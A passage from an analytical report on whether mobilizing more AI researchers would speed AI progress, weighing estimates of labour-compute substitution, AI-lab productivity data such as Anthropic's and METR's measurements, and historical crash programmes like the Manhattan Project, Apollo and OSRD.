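| 0.71 | 1.38 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times | No limit |

If a programme doubles the number of researchers, the value of σ makes little difference to the gain unless it is close to zero. The weight on researchers matters more. At a σ of 1, lowering that weight from a half to a third cuts the gain from 1.41 times to 1.26 times. If the number of researchers increases tenfold, σ makes a large difference.

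The parallel exponent λ then reduces the effect on the pace of discovery. If λ is 0.5, an effort 1.33 to 1.41 times today's makes discovery only 1.15 to 1.19 times as fast.

These figures also depend on the assumption that people and compute are roughly in balance now. If companies had far more chips than their researchers could use, hiring would help more. But companies pay top researchers very highly and spend heavily on chips, which suggests that both are scarce.

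### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

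Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants to keep costs down should respond by using more compute per researcher. If the relative price halves, compute per researcher should quadruple if σ is 2, but rise only 1.41-fold if σ is 0.5, because extra chips are then of limited use without extra people. The companies had increased their compute per employee enormously, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that people and compute replace each other easily.

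They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same behaviour can produce both answers. As a simplified example, suppose the price of compute halves, frontier training runs become ten times as large, and a company uses ten times as much research compute with the same staff and pay. Buying ten times as much compute at half the price implies a σ of 3.3. But each near-frontier experiment now needs ten times as much compute, so it costs five times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments, which implies a σ of 0.

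The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The ratio of one third comes from The Information's reporting on OpenAI's spending in 2024, which listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch AI says it isn't clear what those categories mean. Its own estimate for that year implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for other research and development as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time, but the true ratio may have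 changed as the companies grew.

The other figures have problems too, because the headcounts include salespeople and managers as well as researchers, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which would mean that people and compute are slightly hard to substitute for each other, not easy. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

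### Are factories a better guide?

Economists have much more data on how labour and machinery combine in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that their estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and machinery have equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up production at most 2-fold at the lowest estimate and 100-fold at the highest. For American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, the limit is about 6-fold.

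Forethought expects σ to be higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, and better algorithms let them run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Most economic estimates also cover short periods, before an industry has had time to reorganize around a new mix of labour and machinery, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

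Some of these arguments are weaker for a surge of people, because Forethought was considering AI researchers. Automated researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days, whereas people could take years. Newly recruited physicists also don't think faster than the existing staff. But Forethought's warning about extrapolating too far from the estimates barely applies to a modest surge. Economists typically estimated σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, which is close to how much doubling the staff would change it.

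### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company suddenly replacing each employee with 30 AI copies. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough extra compute to run them, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

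| | Speedup of a past project | Speedup of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Researcher 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Researcher 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| Researcher 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| Researcher 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought gives an overall range of 2 to 20 times. If compute were the only limit, with equal weights and a λ of 1, that range would correspond to a σ between 0.5 and 0.93. If duplicated work also slowed the copies down, σ would be higher.

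Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time and compute that experiments need. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run. They disagreed about how much it would help to plan experiments better. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5% to five times. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could achieve much more.

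The sample was small and unrepresentative, with five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best reflect those of researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario is also more favourable than a national surge because the copies would think faster and already know the job, so 900 times as many human researchers would probably achieve less than was estimated for the copies.

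### The slow company

A thought experiment supports the opposite view, that more labour could greatly speed up research even with fixed compute. It compares an ordinary future AI company with one that has much less labour and one that has much more. All three use the same total compute, measured in years of running one H100, a common AI chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
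|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier company | Typical of a frontier company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The slow company has plenty of chips but hardly any time to think about what to do with them. Proponents of the argument guess that the normal company could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. They see no reason why extra labour should stop helping at the amount today's companies happen to have. They conclude that the step from the normal company to the automated one should also speed up research at least tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold.

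One objection is that the slow company would struggle for reasons unrelated to the value of labour. It can't finish an ordinary training run in a week, and it uses methods developed with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its research and might do much better.

Other critics argue that progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. Proponents reply that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, far faster than the number of researchers, yet both remain useful. They take this as evidence that the ratio of researchers to compute can vary widely. But the largest training runs have also grown enormously, so the number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than the amount of compute. If researchers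 learn little from smaller tests, a vastly larger workforce might soon run out of useful things to do.

Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, while algorithms have kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues collect growth rates that are consistent with such a fall. The compute used in training runs has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would fall by about a fifth to a third each year. A company could still have avoided the decline by increasing its research compute faster than the world did.

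Forethought's argument makes a σ of zero unlikely, because progress would have slowed if σ were zero. The argument is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5, because a growing number of researchers could have partly made up for the shortage of experiments.

In the table, the automated company has more workers, who are also much better and have 50 times as long to work. A government that hires 4,000 ordinary researchers changes only the headcount, so someone could accept the whole argument about AI workers and still expect little from mobilization.

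### A rough set of weights

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research offers a simpler calculation in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to claims about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. He multiplies labour^0.55 by compute^0.45, which is the formula above with a σ of 1 and a weight of 0.55 on labour.

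He chose the weights by judgement rather than measurement. He also considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and expects the formula to become less reliable when an input grows more than about thirtyfold.

Greenblatt's labour term refers to how fast people work. If everyone worked twice as fast, research would move 1.46 times as fast, or between 1.23 and 1.62 times as fast with the alternative weights. He stresses that adding people helps much less than speeding them up. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of people would make research 1.21 times as fast, or between 1.11 and 1.27 times as fast with the alternative weights.

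Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. On his central weights, doubling the number of researchers would therefore speed up overall AI progress by about 14%. He similarly reasons in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering raises the overall pace by only 15% to 20%.

### Adding people, chips or both

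Adding researchers without adding compute would help most in work that needs little compute. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that extra labour could find much better ways to prompt models and to connect them to other software. New researchers could also write more efficient chip software, which would let existing chips run more experiments. That gain is limited, however. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, software that already reaches 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

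Compute per researcher might recover quickly after a hiring surge. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so a company that doubled its staff could return to its old level in that time if its own supply kept pace. But frontier training runs would also keep growing, so each researcher might still have fewer near-frontier experiments than before the surge. The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is largely about which of these measures matters.

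A shortage of compute does not limit extra researchers if compute grows in proportion to their number. If researchers and experimental compute both double, research effort doubles whatever σ is. With a λ of 0.5, the pace of progress then rises by a factor of 1.41, compared with 1.15 to 1.19 from doubling researchers alone. At a σ of 0.5, doubling both inputs raises effort more than hiring ten times as many researchers without adding compute, which raises it by a factor of only 1.8.

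Compute costs much more than researchers. Hiring 5,000 researchers might cost $6 billion a year, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, including what it needs to serve customers. Increasing the total supply of chips would also be hard, because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted more compute quickly would have to take chips from other uses, which is easier in the United States than in China, where chips are scarcer.

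Chips can also be useful sooner than recruits, because researchers with a backlog of experiments could use new chips at once, while recruits need training first. A state that wants results within two or three years would therefore do better to secure computing power first and hire as that computing power becomes available.

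## What has the surge of AI research assistants shown?

Since 2025, AI companies have been adding research labour faster than any government could recruit people, by having staff direct AI agents that write code, run experiments and work overnight. This is the closest thing yet to a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers.

Adding AI research assistants differs from hiring more researchers. A company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, and none needs a training period. But copies of one model share the same tendencies, so they probably duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would. Agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. And they have helped much more with coding than with deciding what to study, whereas a good human recruit can learn to do both.

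### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude models wrote only a few percent of the company's code when it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90% in October.

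In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to discount such estimates. Kwa, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models), points to an earlier METR experiment with open-source programmers. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%.

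The amount of code a typical Anthropic engineer added each day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's stock-market filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it didn't gain four years of research.

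In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of research and development that AI performs. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy rated how much of the work AI did.

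By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

The 26% figure depends on Claude's judgement of itself, and it measures who does the work rather than how fast research goes. If those tasks had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers would have 1.35 times as much time for everything else. Most of any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together.

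### From lines of code to research progress

In July 2026, Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, the uplift is the factor by which code increased, raised to the power of coding's share of working time, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83.

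Output per researcher comes to between 2.75 and 2.91 times the old level, whether coding is a poor or a good replacement for other research work, such as thinking and writing. If it is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding and more on other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a speedup of about five times is enough.

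Applying Kwa's model to the other quarters shows that this stability is a coincidence of the number eight.

| | Code per engineer | Uplift if coding replaces other work poorly (σ = 0.5) | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if coding replaces other work well (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
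| Third quarter of 2026 | 45 times | 3.68 | 6.71 | 12.2 |

The third-quarter figure could reflect a further gain anywhere from modest to huge. Code output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but the value of the research seems unlikely to have risen as much.

Kwa had doubts even about the eightfold figure, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's earlier experiment with ten programmers, finished tasks contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much new code when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, useful code rose only 4.4-fold. The uplift then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code.

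Researchers may also produce code that is barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and redoing all of a project's statistics to check one result. Some people may write more code simply because it has become fun. But if AI made the non-coding half of the job even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

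A company's research doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do, because research also needs compute. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. This is much closer than 2.83 to what Anthropic reported in April 2026, when it described the effect of AI as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress. It said the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

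Anthropic's statement still implies a weaker link between labour and progress than Kwa's calculation does. The company estimated that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post that supplied the weights, guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. He also doubted that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive.

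### Did AI progress speed up in 2026?

By August 2026, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

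METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

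The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

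Epoch AI's own index suggests a similar figure for the whole industry. The top score rose from 154 in November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, to 174 a year later with Claude Fable 5.2. The average gain since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have begun. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic found that its index had sped up 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The higher estimate depended on very few models.

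Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to research labour. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score had already increased by 90% in April 2024, before agents did much research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks factors other than AI probably also contributed to the speedup in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the overall change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

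These numbers give a rough estimate of how strongly progress responds to research labour. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times and AI caused the same share, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. With an uplift of 2.8 times per researcher, each 1% increase in research labour would have raised the pace by about 0.3% to 0.5%.

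The uplift in that calculation is uncertain and changed during the year. The result also applies to faster researchers rather than more researchers, so a hiring surge should achieve less. But the figures are evidence against the extreme view that extra labour achieves nothing unless experimental compute grows with it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year.

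### Can agents choose the experiments?

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code, and Anthropic says people are still better than AI at this kind of judgement.

Anthropic's own test shows that human researchers' advantage over models in choosing what to do next is shrinking. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew the outcome, then compared their answers with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures don't show that the models had better judgement, because Anthropic had picked cases where the human chose poorly. In 127 cases where the human had chosen well,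 the models did better only about 20% of the time.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a fairer comparison between humans and AI. They wrote eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and training existing models further. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and their best attempt set the standard.

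The best expert needed on average 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 for the model, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, however, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models reached a good solution much sooner but did not suddenly start finding far better ones.

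The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the models' submissions against the research literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either. Most submissions combined known methods, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for humans or models to show originality.

The tasks also left out some of the hardest parts of frontier research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and participants received a reliable score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The best experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

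Even so, the result matters for mobilization, because a shortage of experimental compute is one of the main reasons to expect little from adding researchers. An agent that gets the same answer in half the computing time eases that shortage, while a newly trained human researcher probably makes it worse.

### Is progress feeding on itself?

If better AI speeds up research enough, progress keeps accelerating even when a company adds no people or chips. A government's researchers could then start this process sooner, but would make little difference once it was under way.

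Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be to keep progress from slowing. On past trends, raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume a return to research of 1, which means research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress at the same rate. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or progress gradually slows.

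They then compared this threshold with the gains so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown any gain from using AI. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as the survey suggested, their productivity rose about 9% per point. On that estimate, the feedback was real but below the threshold for sustaining itself.

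The 9% is probably too high for the whole period, because it relies on the survey and measures individual researchers' output rather than total research effort, which includes compute. Kwa's 1.77 gives less than 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 8% if the return to research is 2, which is within Forethought's range, and a gain of 9% would then be enough. It rises to about 31% if the return is 0.5.

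Jaffe and Sherburn add another kind of feedback, since models that choose experiments better get more out of the same chips. If the recent trend in TasteVal held for frontier research, each point on the index would be worth about 15% more experimental compute. In a company where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, that could push the feedback past the threshold for most plausible values. It might not if people still received a third of research spending. No company is close to that much automation yet, as Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August.

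### Are human researchers worth more or less?

Suppose a team of 100 people with agents does the work of 250 people without them. If the agents could do their share without supervision, they would be adding the work of 150 people. Hiring another 100 people would then raise the total from 250 to 350, a gain of 40% instead of the 100% before agents. With Greenblatt's weight on labour and a λ of 0.5, that 40% gain would make research go about 10% faster.

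If every agent needs a person to direct it, the second 100 people can direct as many agents as the first 100, and together they do as much work as 500 people without agents. Research goes 21% faster, the same proportional gain as doubling the staff gave before agents existed, and each recruit adds as much work as 2.5 recruits once did. The company also needs enough chips to run the extra agents.

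Current evidence is closer to the second case. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now generate far more ideas than they can pursue. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the organization expects of employees, even though two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

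The shortage is of people who can tell whether a result is trustworthy or a problem is worth solving. New employees at Anthropic usually start with tasks that someone else has specified and choose their own problems only after gaining experience. Agents have taken over much of that early work, so they may have made experienced researchers more valuable and beginners less so, while a mass recruitment programme would supply mostly beginners.

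Timing makes this worse for a government, because nobody can say which parts of AI research will still need people when new doctoral students graduate. Moving experienced scientists into AI from other fields depends less on predicting that, because they already know how to judge evidence and could start directing AI agents within months.

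## What did the crash programmes for the bomb and the Moon achieve?

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a state quickly moving experienced scientists into a new field. In late 1942 the American atomic bomb existed only on paper. The project tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969. China built atomic and hydrogen bombs and launched a satellite under a programme it calls "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

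| | Full commitment | First success | Time taken | People | Cost relative to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | December 1942 | July 1945 | 2.6 years | 125,310 at the peak, about 500,000 in all | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Soviet bomb project | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | About 600,000 in all | No reliable figure |
| Apollo | May 1961 | July 1969 | 8.2 years | About 411,000 at the peak, including NASA's other work | 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
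| Two Bombs, One Satellite | January 1955 | October 1964 (atomic bomb) | 9.8 years | No reliable figure | About 1% of GDP a year for the atomic bomb |

Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its American figures from a once-secret report on the project's staff. The Soviet figure is less reliable because Wellerstein mentions it only as an estimate seen elsewhere. The American cost shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that China's atomic bomb cost 10.7 billion yuan over ten years, about a tenth of the country's GDP in 1957.

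### Few of the people were researchers

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, employed at most a couple of thousand people, less than 2% of the project's peak workforce. Physicists and chemists also worked on the bomb at universities such as Chicago and Berkeley, so researchers' share of the workforce was higher. But most of the workforce built and ran factories. These workers left so often that the project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, nearly five times its peak staff.

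Most of the money also went to production rather than research. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending by the end of 1945 at roughly $1.9 billion. About $1.6 billion of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos and other research and development cost $144 million, or 8% of the total.

Much of the money sped up the project by letting it try several methods at once, where a cheaper project would have tried them one after another. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors for making plutonium. In mid-1944, Los Alamos discovered that its simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from the reactors. It moved many of its staff to a harder design and had a working bomb a year later, while Oak Ridge went on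 producing uranium for the simpler one.

Apollo also relied mostly on industry. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that the workforce of NASA and its contractors grew from 40,700 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the total. The contractors' engineers also did a lot of research and development, but the figures don't separate them from the people who built the hardware.

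Data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to the fuel plants. A government that divided its AI budget as the Manhattan Project did would spend most of it on chips and electricity, and relatively little on extra researchers.

### What they knew at the start

Physicists understood the basic principle of the bomb before the project began. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could make a powerful bomb. A team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, a few weeks before President Roosevelt gave the project final approval. The main unknowns were how to make enough fuel and how to assemble it quickly enough to explode.

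Early plans for the Manhattan Project badly underestimated its cost. The Congressional Research Service compares an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944 with a final cost of $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* gives a factor of five, apparently because it starts from a later or broader estimate.

The other programmes began with more knowledge and technology already in place. The Soviet Union knew that a bomb was possible and had detailed information about the American design. Apollo's engineers relied on well-established physics, and work on the huge engine for their Moon rocket had begun before President Kennedy set the goal in 1961. Kantor and Whalley describe the Moon race as mostly combining existing technologies or speeding up their development.

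China had Soviet help until the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, and it had foreign-trained scientists. Of the 23 scientists the government honoured for the programme in 1999, 21 had studied abroad. One was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile programme after the United States deported him in 1955.

Frisch and Peierls could estimate how much fuel a bomb needed, but nobody can calculate what a frontier AI system needs to reach a given ability. Test scores rise steadily with training compute, which gives some guidance on how much to build but not on which new method will work. A crash programme in AI therefore has to leave more room for failed ideas.

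### How long would it have taken otherwise?

No study gives a reliable date for the first atomic bomb in a world without the Manhattan Project, so the best evidence comes from countries with good physicists and smaller programmes. Germany had a head start in fission research but never committed the people and resources needed to produce a bomb, and it had none when the war ended. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952.

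Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that without the Nazis, no government in the 1940s would have paid for a crash programme, and reactors, which are expensive, would have developed much more slowly. This is plausible, and the project probably brought the bomb forward by at least several years. We can't tell how many from the date of Britain's first bomb, because knowledge from the American project would have sped Britain up, while its shortage of money after the war would have slowed it down.

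A central programme can also lose time. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* blames General Leslie Groves, the project's director, for choosing gaseous diffusion over centrifuges in 1942. It claims that engineers could have made centrifuges work within another six months, while diffusion plants lacked a vital component until 1944. The six-month figure is doubtful, because Soviet and captured German engineers did not develop a practical centrifuge until the 1950s. But if Groves did choose wrongly, the project's other routes to bomb fuel limited the delay.

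Without Apollo, the first crewed Moon landing could have come decades later. Nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972, which suggests that scientific curiosity and private demand would not have been enough to fund a landing in the 1960s.

China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb. France, a richer country, took eight and a half years, and its leaders gave the hydrogen bomb a low priority for much of that time. The gap shows how much a state's determination can matter even when the basic science is the same.

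### The American monopoly lasted four years

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. In July 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Espionage was part of the reason. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If so, the monopoly would have lasted about six or seven years instead of four. Soviet physicists successfully tested a better bomb of their own design in 1951, which supports his estimate.

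Knowing the design was not enough without a large effort to build the bomb. The Soviet Union had stolen the design but still needed fuel and factories. It had little uranium at first, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, reckoned that about 100 tonnes found in Germany in 1945 had saved a year. If Wellerstein's figure is right, the Soviet project also employed about the same share of its country's population as the American one. Britain had learned much of the same information legitimately, as a wartime partner, but its programme was smaller and started later, and it produced a bomb three years after the Soviet Union did.

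The Americans also gave away useful information. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and a few days later the US government published an official account of how the project had made its fuel. The attack also led Stalin to turn the small atomic project he had supported since 1943 into a crash programme in August 1945. American mobilization brought the bomb sooner, but it also prompted the rival programme that ended the American lead.

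The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was shorter than on the atomic bomb, although spies contributed much less to the Soviet design this time. The United States tested a full design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later, in November 1955.

Apollo shows that a surge can also overturn a rival's lead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, but the United States landed people on the Moon first. The Soviet government did not commit to a landing until 1964, and rival design bureaus competed for its money. All four test flights of its Moon rocket failed. The United States gained its lead partly because the Soviet response was late and divided, and a government can't count on a rival in AI responding the same way.

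### The wartime research office

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organized American wartime science from 1941, is a better model than the Manhattan Project for a government that wants to mobilize researchers. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people often invoke the Manhattan Project when they discuss wartime science, although atomic fission was only one of dozens of programmes that OSRD started.

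SCSP's *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) reports that OSRD spent more than $536 million, roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost, through about 2,500 contracts. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its work already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. OSRD left its researchers in universities and companies, paid the overheads and let them run their own research. They developed a fuse that set off a shell near its target and helped bring penicillin into mass production. MIT's radar laboratory employed more than 4,000 people at its peak, more than Los Alamos.

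OSRD did this mainly by redirecting existing scientists, and other research suffered. Its director, Vannevar Bush, wrote in 1945 that the country had been "living on our fat" and asked for scholarships to train a new generation of researchers.

Gross and Sampat also studied what happened after the war. They divided patents into regional technology clusters, such as electronics in one area, and measured the share of each cluster's patents that came from OSRD funding in the 1940s (ITIF, *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation*, 2023). A cluster with twice the OSRD share produced 30% more patents by 1970 and had more than twice the high-tech manufacturing employment by 1980.

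OSRD sought out the best-prepared laboratories, so some of those clusters might have grown faster than others anyway. Comparisons between clusters also can't show how much of the growth was diverted from other places. The gains took decades to build up, so they support long-term research funding more than a surge meant to win a race within five years.

### What the Moon race did for the economy

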